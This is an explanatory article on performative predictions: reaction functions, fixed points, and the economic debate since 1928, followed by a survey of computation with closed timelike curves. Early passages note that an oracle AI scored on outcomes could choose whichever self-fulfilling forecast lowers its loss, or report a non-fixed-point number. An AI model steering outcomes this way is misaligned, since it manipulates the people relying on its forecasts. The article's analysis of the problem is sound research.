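# Fixed-point and postselection models of predictors whose outputs shape the future

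## What is a prediction that shapes its own outcome?

Some predictions change the probability of what they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts, which move market prices, and election forecasts, which move turnout. Machine learning researchers call such predictions *performative*. A performative prediction is accurate only if it is still right after people have reacted to it. Finding one means solving an equation that may have no solution, one solution or several. Economists and sociologists have argued about this problem since the 1920s, and theorists of computation know the same equation from thought experiments about computers in time loops.

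The problem matters for AI safety because of a proposal known as *oracle AI*, an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) traces the proposal to work by Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom in the early 2010s. The hope is that a system that forecasts but pursues no goals of its own would be safer than one that acts, and still useful. But as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by its answers. The same paper notes that this is dangerous because, if several answers would each come true once given, a predictor scored against actual outcomes can, at least in principle, pick whichever one lowers its loss.

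### The reaction function and its fixed points

Suppose a newspaper's AI announces that a certain bank will suffer a run with probability p. Some depositors read this and withdraw their money. Let f(p) be the probability of a run once p is public. The function f is the *reaction function*. It captures everything between the announcement and the outcome, including how many people read the forecast, how much they believe it, and what they do next, and it averages over the background factors that the forecaster doesn't know. With more than two possible outcomes, p and f(p) become lists of probabilities that each add up to one, and the definition otherwise stays the same.

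A *fixed point* is a prediction p with f(p) = p. Announce it, let everyone react, and it is still accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty, for a practical reason. If f(p) can lie far from p, a reader who sees "20%" can conclude nothing from it, since the announcement may itself have pushed the true figure to 70%. (Strictly, their f gives what the forecaster believes after making the prediction. They assume a highly capable forecaster, whose beliefs are a good guide to the real probabilities.)

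They also call any fixed point "self-fulfilling", which is broader than the ordinary use of the word. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", defines it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a belief that is false at the start and provokes behaviour that makes it true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. A correct forecast of the comet's return is also a fixed point, because the reaction function is flat and its one value is the right answer, but the forecast is not self-fulfilling in Merton's sense.

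With the bank, unlike the comet, a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this counterfactual part of his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. A *self-defeating* prediction, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed only in a footnote, makes people react in a way that stops it from coming true.

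### Three forms of answer

The oracle can answer "will there be a run on the bank?" in three forms. Even if the audience's reaction makes a correct answer impossible in one form, a correct answer may be easy to give in another.

A prediction can name an outcome, such as "there will be a run", and is then right or wrong on the day. An oracle that names outcomes is *right every time* if the outcome it announces occurs each time events play out.

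The oracle can instead announce a sampled outcome. It draws "run" or "no run" at random, with some chosen frequency, and readers see only the result. A language model asked to write tomorrow's headline does roughly this, since it produces one of many possible texts. The oracle can then succeed in a weaker sense by being *right in distribution*, which means that announced and actual outcomes have the same overall frequencies, even if they differ on a given day.

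A little algebra shows what that takes. Let a be the probability of a run after the announcement "run", and b the probability of a run after the announcement "no run". If the oracle announces "run" with frequency q, then runs occur with frequency qa + (1 − q)b. Setting this equal to q gives q = b / (1 − a + b). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, for instance, q is one third. The oracle then announces a run on a third of all days, and runs happen on a third of all days, though on about 13% of days the announcement and the event don't match. (The formula breaks down only when a = 1 and b = 0. Then readers always do as announced, and every q works.)

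The remaining form is a published probability, such as "the chance of a run is 60%". The reaction function above describes this case, and the prediction is accurate when f(p) = p. A single day can't confirm or refute the prediction. If the newspaper prints 60% on many days, runs should follow on 60% of those days.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give the newspaper example a definite reaction function:

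f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Substituting 0.6 into f shows that it is a fixed point. The brackets become 0.5, 0 and −0.3, so their product is 0 and f(0.6) = 0.6. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are also fixed points, because each makes one bracket zero. At any other value, all three brackets are non-zero and the forecast is wrong. For p = 0.3, the brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, their product is 0.036, and f(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246. A newspaper that prints 30% has therefore printed too high a number, partly because printing it affects the outcome.

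| Announced probability of a run | Probability of a run after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

So the newspaper could accurately forecast 10%, 60% or 90%. The bank's books and depositors are the same in all three cases. Requiring accuracy rules out every other number but doesn't determine which of these three to publish, even though the bank will probably survive one of the forecasts and probably not survive another.

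### When an accurate forecast exists

On a graph with the announced probability p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability f(p) on the vertical axis, accurate forecasts are the points where the curve of f meets the diagonal line. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If f is continuous, meaning that the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal at least once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes, since it implies that every continuous function from probability distributions to probability distributions has at least one fixed point. The theorem doesn't limit how many fixed points there are or provide a method for finding one.

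Guaranteeing a unique fixed point requires a stronger assumption, that changing the forecast changes the resulting probability by a smaller amount. The *Lipschitz constant* of f is the smallest number L such that changing the announcement by some amount changes the resulting probability by at most L times that amount. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, if L is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point. If there were two, p and q, f would leave both unchanged, so the distance between them would stay the same. But when L is below 1, f shrinks the distance between any two points, so there can't be a second fixed point.

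In a town where the forecast matters but not very much, f(p) might be 0.2 + 0.5p. Then L is 0.5 and the only fixed point is 40%. A forecaster could find it by trial and error. If the newspaper prints 0% and then prints each true figure as its next forecast, the true figures are 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and the distance to 40% halves each time. The bank-run function has three fixed points, so it must fail the test. Its slope reaches about 1.245 near p = 0.53, so depositors there amplify differences between forecasts. Even if there is only one fixed point, the oracle may not report it, since Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can sometimes score better with a different number.

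A single contrarian is enough to break continuity too. A very rich depositor might read the newspaper and do the opposite, starting a run if it predicts "no run" and propping up the bank if it predicts "run". A deterministic audience can react to a yes-or-no announcement in only four ways. It can produce a run regardless or no run regardless, and in either case one answer is right. It can do as announced, which makes both answers right. Or it can do the reverse, as the contrarian does, which makes both answers wrong, so the oracle has no correct answer to give, however intelligent it is.

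For the contrarian, a = 0 and b = 1, so the formula gives q = 1/2. An oracle that samples its prediction by tossing a fair coin each morning therefore matches the distribution of outcomes, but it is still wrong every day because the contrarian does the opposite of what it predicts.

Whether a published probability p can be accurate depends on how the contrarian responds to it. Let f(p) be the resulting probability of a run. If he starts a run when p is below 50% and prevents one otherwise, f drops from 1 to 0 at 50% without touching the diagonal, so it has no fixed point. If he instead causes a run with probability 1 − p, f is continuous and a prediction of 50% is correct. A large crowd of contrarians with different thresholds would also tend to smooth out the jump, which is one reason to expect continuity more often from populations than from individuals.

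Perdomo removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise over the published number. Against the contrarian with the sharp threshold, a newspaper could print 49% on half the days and 51% on the other half. The average forecast is 50%, and runs occur on 50% of days. Sorting the days by forecast reveals that a run follows every 49% and never follows a 51%, but the forecasts pass a cruder check that treats 49% and 51% almost alike. More generally, Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn from data to pass a collection of checks fixed in advance nearly perfectly, whatever the reaction function, as long as some algorithm can pass the same checks against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. He also shows that forecasts can pass such checks and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

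### The argument among economists, 1928 to 1954

In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning never ends. Holmes is a contrarian because he wants to be wherever Moriarty does not predict. Morgenstern was right that a prediction naming the stop where Holmes will get off must fail if Holmes learns of it. *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which Morgenstern wrote with the mathematician John von Neumann, returns to the example and ends the regress by having both men choose at random.

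Merton's bank example shows that public reactions can also make a baseless forecast come true. His main concern was race relations in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions as supposed strikebreakers, which left thousands of those workers with few jobs open to them except strikebreaking. Merton noted that the prophet can then cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. A good track record therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster, including an oracle AI, foresaw events or helped to cause them.

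In separate 1954 papers, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's theorem to answer Morgenstern's doubt. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains their reasoning. Grunberg and Modigliani consider the market for an ordinary commodity. Suppliers plan around the publicly predicted price P, so the actual price p depends on it through some function R, with p = R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, there is a prediction P* with R(P*) = P*, and a forecaster who publishes it will be right. Simon made the same argument for election polls and the votes they influence. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the real difficulty of social forecasting is making a correct private prediction, and that publishing it adds no insurmountable obstacle.

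This refutes the claim of impossibility, but the forecaster must still find P*. That requires knowing R, which depends on how far suppliers will believe the forecast, since every degree of belief gives a different R and a different P*. Palacio-Vera remarks that the right prediction may exist without the forecaster ever knowing it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

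Palacio-Vera's own model separates two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road on which they expect a traffic jam. A public made up of hermits, like Morgenstern's contrarians, tends to give a reaction function that falls as p rises. If there are enough of them to smooth out the jumps, the curve is continuous and meets the diagonal exactly once, so the oracle has a single accurate answer. Trackers give a rising curve, which can meet the diagonal many times and leave the oracle several accurate answers to choose from.

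### A machine that defies prediction

The contrarian's trick doesn't depend on free will or chance. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light, wired so that the input "green" makes it flash red and the input "red" makes it flash green. Such a box is easy to build. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and can calculate everything that will happen. Suppose this intelligence must predict which light will flash and feed its prediction into the box. Determinism seems to imply that the prediction will be correct, but the wiring implies that it will be wrong.

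Ismael's solution has two parts. First, nothing inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. No signal travels faster than light, so at any moment some distant events that will help determine tomorrow cannot yet have left a trace here. Second, the predictor's task has a logical problem that would remain even if the predictor had complete information about the past. The data affect the colour of the light only through the prediction itself. To work out what the box will do, the predictor must first know what it is going to predict, and each answer it reaches changes what it was calculating. A bystander who watches the input and keeps quiet can easily predict what the box will do.

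In a friendlier counterpart to this trick, someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays is correct. This is the purest case of the obedient audience. Ismael observes that the oracle can then choose its answer without any constraint from the evidence.

Ismael also compares the box with a rocket described by the philosopher John Earman. The rocket launches a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. The probe therefore seems to launch if and only if it doesn't launch. An ordinary prediction doesn't require anything to travel back in time. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Rennick, 2021) distinguishes prophecies that form true causal loops, in which the future event helps to cause the prophecy, from those that form plain causal chains. In one of Rennick's examples, a fortune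 teller says that a man will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day from then on. Like the fortune teller's prophecy, the prediction of an oracle AI that models its readers and solves f(p) = p forms a plain causal chain, because nothing reaches the AI from the future.

Time loops are relevant because they impose the same equation. The state that enters the loop must equal the state that leaves it. The physicist David Deutsch's version of this condition requires only that probability distributions match. Complexity theorists used it to work out exactly which problems a computer in such a loop could solve.

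Their results use four classes of yes-or-no problems. A panel of on-off switches and a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off" can illustrate all four.

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as whether one given setting of the switches obeys every rule.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer, such as whether any setting at all obeys every rule.
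- **PP** contains the problems that come down to whether a fast randomised computation says yes with probability above one half, by however small a margin, such as whether more than half of all settings obey every rule.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, however long it takes, such as whether the first of two players who set the switches in turn can force a result that obeys every rule.

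Each class contains the ones listed before it. Most complexity theorists believe that all four are different, but nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

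## How much could be computed if nature had to make a time loop consistent?

A *closed timelike curve* (CTC) is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations of general relativity contain such paths, though nobody knows whether any exist. A computer on a CTC could receive its own output as input. *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines* (Deutsch, 1991) proposed the consistency condition that complexity theorists have used to study such computers. Their results also show how much computation an oracle's search for announcements that match events can involve.

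### Deutsch's condition

The familiar obstacle to time travel is the grandfather paradox. *One time-traveling bit is as good as logarithmically many* (O'Donnell and Say, 2014) describes a scientist who sends a bomb into the past to kill his grandfather in childhood. Neither possible history is consistent, because if the bomb arrives, the scientist never exists to send it, and if it doesn't arrive, he grows up and sends it.

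If the world must always be in one definite state, the experiment can't happen. Deutsch considers a traveller who writes down something his older self says and later, as the older self, deliberately does not say it. He points out that, in classical physics, people who would behave like this do not travel in time.

Deutsch's way out is to let the state at the start of the loop be a probability distribution. *Deutsch consistency* is the condition that the distribution entering the loop equals the one leaving it. If the bomb arrives with probability r, then the scientist exists and sends it with probability 1 − r. Setting these equal gives r = 1/2. (Deutsch worked with quantum states. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, note that the idea works just as well with ordinary probabilities, which are enough for most of what follows.)

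A loop with finitely many possible states always has a consistent distribution. To prove this, Deutsch takes any distribution, runs it through the loop's computation N times, and averages all the distributions along the way. Running this average through the computation once more removes the first distribution from the sum and adds a new one at the end, so the average changes by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. As N grows, some sequence of these averages therefore converges to a distribution that the computation leaves unchanged. In the bomb example, the states alternate between "arrives" and "doesn't arrive", so the running average approaches a probability of one half for each. Mathematicians call a distribution that a random process leaves unchanged a *stationary distribution*.

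### The loop as a predictor

The loop model also describes the newspaper's oracle, in the version that draws an outcome at random and prints it. The announcement corresponds to the state entering the loop, the world's response to the computation inside the loop, and the actual outcome to the state leaving the loop. Let M(x, y) be the probability that outcome y follows announcement x. If the oracle announces each x with frequency π(x), then y occurs with frequency equal to the sum of π(x)M(x, y) over all x. Deutsch consistency requires this sum to equal π(y). For two outcomes, this is the equation that gave q = b / (1 − a + b) for the bank run.

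Deutsch's proof shows that an oracle of this kind always has a consistent set of frequencies, whoever its readers are. They don't have to react smoothly, because they see only the sampled outcome. A published probability has no such guarantee, as the contrarian with the sharp threshold showed. Sampled announcements would also lose the guarantee if readers learned the frequencies and reacted to them.

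The condition applies to frequencies, so no single announcement has to come true. The coin-tossing oracle meets the condition against the contrarian depositor, who plays the same role as the scientist with the bomb, but its announcement is wrong every day.

Time travel under Deutsch's condition has the same feature. Deutsch analyses a particle that will travel to the past unless an older version of itself arrives and diverts it. Afterwards there are either two particles or none, each with probability one half. There are two if an older particle arrived and diverted the younger one. There are none if no older particle arrived, because the younger one then left for the past.

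Deutsch can accept this because he believes that quantum mechanics describes many parallel universes. In a note published by Edge, he writes that time travellers who tried to enact a paradox would arrive in a universe where those events happened. A traveller who leaves one universe and arrives in another creates no contradiction, as long as departures and arrivals balance across all the universes. This explanation does not apply to the newspaper, because its readers have no second universe in which Tuesday's forecast was right.

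Deutsch's condition can also allow more than one distribution. If a bit goes round a loop unchanged, every distribution over 0 and 1 is consistent. Deutsch suggested a rule for choosing among them, which is relevant to how a prediction gets selected. The results below don't depend on that rule, because they concern computers that give the right answer whichever consistent distribution they receive.

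### Searching with a time loop

Deutsch saw that a loop could do useful work. Take the panel of on-off switches and the list of rules from the definition of NP, and write each setting of n switches as a number x between 0 and 2^n − 1. Aaronson and Watrous describe a loop that does the following:

- If x is a solution, meaning that it obeys every rule, send x back.
- If it isn't, send back x + 1, or 0 if x was the last number.

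Three switches have eight settings, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose only 5 is a solution. Then 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 5, which leads to itself, while 6 leads to 7 and 7 to 0. No number leads to 6, so 6 must have probability zero in a stationary distribution. Only 6 leads to 7, so 7 also has probability zero, and the same reasoning rules out 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, leaving all the probability on 5.

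Now suppose there is no solution. The eight numbers then form a single circle, so each has exactly one predecessor. Every number must be as probable as the one before it, so each has probability 1/8.

The user reads one number from the loop and checks it against the rules. If it obeys them, it is a solution; otherwise, no solution exists. (If there are several solutions, by the same argument all the probability falls on them, in proportions that may vary, and any of them will do.) Every problem in NP translates efficiently into a question about switches and rules, so a computer with such a loop could solve all of them. It would check only one setting, while an ordinary computer following the same procedure step by step might need 2^n steps for n switches, or about 10^30 for 100 switches.

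The oracle predicts which numbered setting readers will report. Readers try the announced setting, then report its number if it works or the next number if it doesn't. If a solution exists, a consistent oracle is right every time. If none exists, the oracle announces all the settings equally often and readers report them all equally often, but every announcement is off by one.

Deutsch found this kind of loop more troubling than the grandfather paradox. Aaronson and Watrous compare it to someone from the present going back to dictate Shakespeare's plays to him. That story contains no contradiction, but the plays exist and nobody wrote them. It violates what Deutsch calls the evolutionary principle, that knowledge comes into existence only through evolutionary processes, which he takes to include rational thought. He hoped physics would have some way to avoid such loops.

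### Why the answer is PSPACE

To study how much more than NP a loop computer could solve, Aaronson and Watrous limit the computation inside the loop to a polynomial number of steps and the loop itself to a polynomial number of bits, p. They reject the idea that a computer could solve anything by working for 10^1000 years and sending the result back to the day it started. That idea ignores the possibility that someone receives the output and then changes the input, and a computation that long isn't feasible just because the answer arrives early. They also require the computer to give the right answer for every stationary distribution.

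Under these rules, loop computers solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The proof has two halves.

**Ordinary memory can replace the loop.** Let C be the function that the loop's program applies to the p bits going round. Assume that C is deterministic, though the result also holds if it tosses coins. An ordinary computer starts with any string of p bits and applies C repeatedly, 2^p times. Only 2^p different strings exist, so some string must have repeated by then, and the sequence cycles from that string's first appearance onwards. The computer therefore ends on a string that is part of a cycle.

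Giving equal probability to every string on that cycle yields a stationary distribution, since C moves each string to the next one. The loop computer must answer correctly for this distribution, and Aaronson and Watrous require certainty here, so no string on the cycle can produce the wrong answer. The ordinary computer can therefore run the loop's program once on its final string and read the answer. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory, and the computer only has to store one string and a counter of about p bits.

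**The loop can replace long computations.** This half of the proof comes from the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Suppose an ordinary machine solves a problem using polynomial memory and possibly exponentially many steps. A *configuration* is a complete snapshot of the machine at one moment, including its memory and its position in the program. The machine has a clock that forces it to stop when time runs out, so it eventually stops whichever configuration it starts from.

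The loop carries a configuration and one extra bit, the control bit. On each pass, the program does one of three things:

- If the machine hasn't finished, advance it by one step and leave the control bit alone.
- If the machine has finished with "yes", return it to its starting configuration and set the control bit to 1.
- If the machine has finished with "no", return it to its starting configuration and set the control bit to 0.

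Each pass is fast because it simulates only one step. From any configuration, the clock eventually makes the machine finish, and the next pass returns it to the start. The machine then carries out the real computation, sets the control bit to the true answer and starts again. From then on the control bit never changes, so the only cycle consists of the configurations of the real computation, each with the correct control bit. The only stationary distribution is uniform over that cycle. The user can therefore read the correct answer from the control bit of a single sample, whichever step of the computation it comes from.

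One can check this by hand for a very short computation, in which the machine goes from A to B to C and finishes there with "yes". If the control bit starts out wrong, the loop passes through A0, B0 and C0, then A1, B1 and C1, and then returns to A1. Nothing leads to A0, so it has probability zero, and so do B0 and C0. The other three states have probability 1/3 each, and all of them carry the answer "yes".

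Unlike the search with switches, this method never checks an answer, so it can settle questions whose answers have no known quick check, such as who wins the game in which two players take turns setting the switches. A false control bit has probability zero because no cycle contains it.

Read as a prediction, the announcement gives one configuration of the machine, and the world responds by advancing the machine one step. The outcome is then always the next configuration, so every announcement is wrong if the computation has more than one. Announcements and outcomes still have exactly the same frequencies, and the control bit is correct every time.

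Most of Aaronson and Watrous's paper is devoted to proving that a quantum computer in the loop, sending quantum bits into the past, could do no more than an ordinary one. Quantum states don't simply cycle, so the argument about repeated strings fails. They instead apply the loop's operation a random number of times, stopping with a small probability z at each step. As z approaches zero, the average result approaches a state that the operation leaves unchanged. They prove that each number describing this average is a ratio of two polynomials in z, and that known methods of parallel computation can compute the limit using polynomial memory. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate the quantum loop within PSPACE, so a quantum computer offers no advantage to someone who already has a time loop.

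### Loops with one definite history

The PSPACE result relies on Deutsch's probabilities. *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems* (Brun 2008, first appeared in 2003) instead assumes that a deterministic computer must have a single definite, consistent history. Its example is a program that looks for a factor of a large number N and begins by checking for a message from the future. If the message contains a factor, the program sends the same factor back in time and stops. Otherwise, it tries every candidate in turn until it finds a factor, and sends that back.

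A history in which no useful message arrives is contradictory, because the computer would then search for the factor, find it and send it back. The factor must therefore be in the message from the start, and the search never runs. Brun noticed that a long search might outlast the computer, in which case no message would be sent and there would be no contradiction. He therefore repeatedly halved the range of candidates, with a separate message for each part, until each search was short enough to finish.

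Brun argued that the same method would solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, although he acknowledged that there is no efficient general way to check their answers. Aaronson and Watrous think the argument fails at this point. On the most natural reading of Brun's model, the loop's fixed point is one definite string. Anyone who has the string can quickly check it by running the loop's program on it once and confirming that the same string comes out, then read off the answer. Finding the string is therefore only an NP search.

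Fortnow's loop avoids this limit because it usually has no definite fixed point. Its consistent state is a probability distribution over a cycle of states that may be exponentially long, so one quick run can't check the whole cycle. Bacon (2003), in *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves*, makes the related criticism that Brun's model permits programs with no consistent history. The search with switches is such a program when there is no solution.

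Baumeler and Wolf (2016), in *Computational tameness of classical non-causal models*, study loops that must each have exactly one definite fixed point. Such loops can solve exactly those problems for which every answer, "yes" or "no", has exactly one quickly checkable proof. If a loop solves a problem, its fixed point is the proof of the answer. Conversely, if a problem has such proofs, a loop can solve it by carrying a candidate proof and a bit for the answer. The loop sets the bit to 1 if the candidate proves "yes" and to 0 if it proves "no". If the candidate proves neither, the loop flips the bit, so that candidate can't be part of a fixed point.

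Factoring, posed as a yes-or-no question, is one of these problems. Most complexity theorists doubt that the hardest problems in NP are among them, because that would mean every "no" answer to a problem in NP also has a quickly checkable proof.

When an announcement exists that will be right every time, finding it is at most an NP search, provided the world's response to a given announcement can be computed in polynomial time. Matching frequencies can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even though it seems to demand less of an oracle.

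### Narrow loops and unlimited ones

Fortnow's construction needs a loop that can carry a snapshot of a whole memory. A loop that carries a single bit corresponds to an oracle that can output only "yes" or "no". If, on each pass, a 0 becomes a 1 with probability u and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability d, the two changes must balance in a stationary distribution, so the bit is 1 with probability u / (u + d). This is the bank-run formula with u = b and d = 1 − a.

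O'Donnell and Say show how such a loop can tell whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. The program picks a setting at random and sends back 1 if it works. Otherwise it usually sends back the bit it received, but with a tiny probability it sends back 0. Suppose there are three switches, one solution and a tiny probability of 1/512. Then u, the chance that a 0 becomes a 1, is 1/8, and d, the chance that a 1 becomes a 0, is 7/8 of 1/512. The bit is therefore 1 with probability 512/519, or about 98.7%. With no solution, u is zero and the bit is certainly 0.

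The long-run balance depends only on the ratio of u to d, however small both are. With 100 switches and one solution, u is about 10^−30, and the bit would almost never change in a simulation on an ordinary computer. The loop produces the long-run balance without repeating the process many times.

Say and Yakaryılmaz (2011) proved in *Computation with narrow CTCs* that a one-bit loop adds exactly the power of *postselection*, which means keeping only the runs of a random process in which a chosen event happened. To imitate postselection, the loop's program makes one random run. If the chosen event happens, the program sends back that run's answer; otherwise it sends back the bit it received. Then u is the probability that the run is kept and its answer is "yes", d is the probability that the run is kept and its answer is "no", and u / (u + d) is the share of "yes" answers among the kept runs.

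Postselection can imitate the loop in turn. The computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs the loop's program on the bit 1, keeps the run only if 0 comes out, and then runs the program afresh on 0 to get its answer. On tails, it does the same with 0 and 1 exchanged. Among the kept runs, the answer comes from the bit 0 with weight d and from the bit 1 with weight u, as in the loop. (If u and d are both zero, no run survives. A minute chance of flipping the bit at random repairs this.)

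A randomised computer with a one-bit loop therefore solves exactly the problems in BPP_path, the class of problems it could solve quickly with postselection. BPP_path contains NP and lies within PP. A quantum computer that sends back one ordinary bit solves exactly the problems in PP.

O'Donnell and Say proved that adding a few bits to the loop doesn't change the class of problems it can solve, as long as the number of states is at most a fixed power of the input's length. An oracle that picks one outcome from a list of moderate length thus has no more computational power than one that answers "yes" or "no". The result doesn't cover an oracle that outputs a page of text, because the number of possible pages grows exponentially with their length.

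Using many one-bit loops in a row also differs from using one. Bacon's method starts with a bit that is 1 if a randomly chosen setting works and 0 otherwise. The computer sends this bit into the past and compares it with the bit that arrives from the future. The two can differ, because Deutsch's condition requires only that they have the same distribution, and his model treats the arriving bit as statistically independent of everything outside the loop. If the original bit is always 0, they never differ, but if it is occasionally 1, they differ almost twice as often as it is 1. The next loop starts with a bit that is 1 if the two differed. With ten switches and one solution, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/1024, and after twelve loops the probability is almost one half. Repeating the whole procedure a few times then reveals whether there is a solution.

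At the other extreme, *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) removes the limit on the loop's size. Some loops then have no consistent distribution. For example, if a loop turns every whole number n into n + 1, the smallest number with positive probability would have to come from a smaller number that also had positive probability, which is impossible. The paper therefore considers only loops that have a consistent distribution, and proves that these can decide the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can answer this for every program.

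Their loop carries a transcript of the program's first steps, and handles it as follows:

- If the transcript is correct and shows the program stopping, send it back unchanged.
- If the transcript is correct and the program is still running, toss a fair coin. Either add one more step or go back to the empty transcript.
- If the transcript contains a mistake, go back to the empty transcript.

If the program stops, the loop can settle only on the full transcript, since every other transcript eventually leads to it and it leads to no other. If the program never stops, the empty transcript has probability 1/2, the one-step transcript 1/4, the two-step transcript 1/8, and so on. The user looks at one sample. If it shows the program still running after one step, which would normally prove nothing, the program must run forever, because that transcript would have probability zero if the program stopped.

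Aaronson and colleagues also show that computers with unlimited time loops can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve if it could look up answers to the halting problem. Quantum computers with such loops again solve no more problems than classical ones.

| What the loop can carry | Randomised computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, or up to a polynomial number of states | BPP_path | PP |
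| A polynomial number of bits | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Strings of any length | Anything solvable with answers to the halting problem | The same |

(For the quantum computer, the first row assumes that the loop carries ordinary bits.)

### Would a real loop behave like this?

The consistent state of a loop can be extremely sensitive to small errors. Aaronson and Watrous give the example of a bit that almost always goes round the loop unchanged. If 1 turns into 0 with a tiny probability and 0 never changes, the only stationary distribution has all its probability on 0. If 0 turns into 1 with a tiny probability and 1 never changes, it has all its probability on 1. Two almost identical loops can therefore have opposite consistent states. The same problem arises for an oracle whose readers nearly always do as announced, because a slight misjudgement of them can move the matching frequencies from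 one extreme to the other.

Deutsch worked out how noise would affect a search loop with one solution. If each pass replaces the number with a random one with probability e, and there are N possible numbers, the solution appears with probability (1 − (1 − e)^N) / (Ne). With e at 1%, that is about 97% for three switches but only about 0.01% for twenty. Fortnow's loop also tolerates only exponentially small errors. Bacon pointed out, however, that error-correcting codes like those designed for quantum computers can reduce errors that far if each component is reasonably reliable. Noise therefore makes the loops harder to build but does not remove their computational power in principle.

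*Can closed timelike curves or nonlinear quantum mechanics improve quantum state discrimination* (Bennett, Leung and colleagues, 2009) raises a deeper objection. A computer should answer whatever question it receives, and some physical process has to choose the question. Suppose a referee tosses a coin to choose between two puzzles with three switches each. The only solution is 2 for one puzzle and 5 for the other. The state arriving from the future is independent of the coin, so it has to be consistent with the mixture of the two puzzles. The numbers 2 and 5 now each stay put half the time and move on half the time, so they have probability 20% each, and the other six numbers have 10% each. The loop therefore supplies the solution to the chosen puzzle only one time in five, whereas it would supply it every time if the puzzle were fixed in advance.

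In ordinary physics, a mixture of inputs produces the corresponding mixture of their outputs. Deutsch's loops break that rule, and Bennett and colleagues call the mistake of ignoring this the "linearity trap". They agree that the PSPACE proof is valid under its own definition, which considers one fixed input at a time. But they argue that a fixed input amounts to a decision made at the beginning of time that depends on nothing else in the universe. If a computer must instead match correct answers to randomly chosen questions, nobody has shown that loops help.

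Aaronson and colleagues reply that essentially any model of time loops has this problem, because it comes from making the rules of probability or quantum mechanics nonlinear. In their view, the remedy would reduce each loop to little more than a fixed set of hints, which is hardly a time loop, and the complexity classes are well defined without it. This reply supports the mathematical results more than the physical model. In *The Metaphysics of D-CTCs*, Dunlap (2015) adds that Deutsch's model depends on structures well beyond quantum theory, so it isn't really a quantum solution to the paradoxes.

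The objection is much weaker when the loop is only a model of a predictor. An oracle receives the question before it answers, so it can search for an announcement that is consistent for that question. The mixture matters only for things the oracle has no information about. If the oracle couldn't determine which of the two puzzles its readers would try, it would be in the same position as the loop, and the best it could do by matching frequencies would be the same 20% for each solution.

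The loop might also be consistent without the computer doing the intended computation. Deutsch's condition applies to the complete physical state inside the loop, including the computer's hardware. Aaronson and colleagues call a state *spurious* if it is physically consistent but doesn't correspond to the intended computation. For example, the computer might never switch on, or its circuit boards might have melted, so that the same broken hardware goes round the loop forever. Engineers can normally make such failures very rare, but their experience comes from a world without time loops. In a time loop, a failure could become more likely because the alternative is a hard computation.

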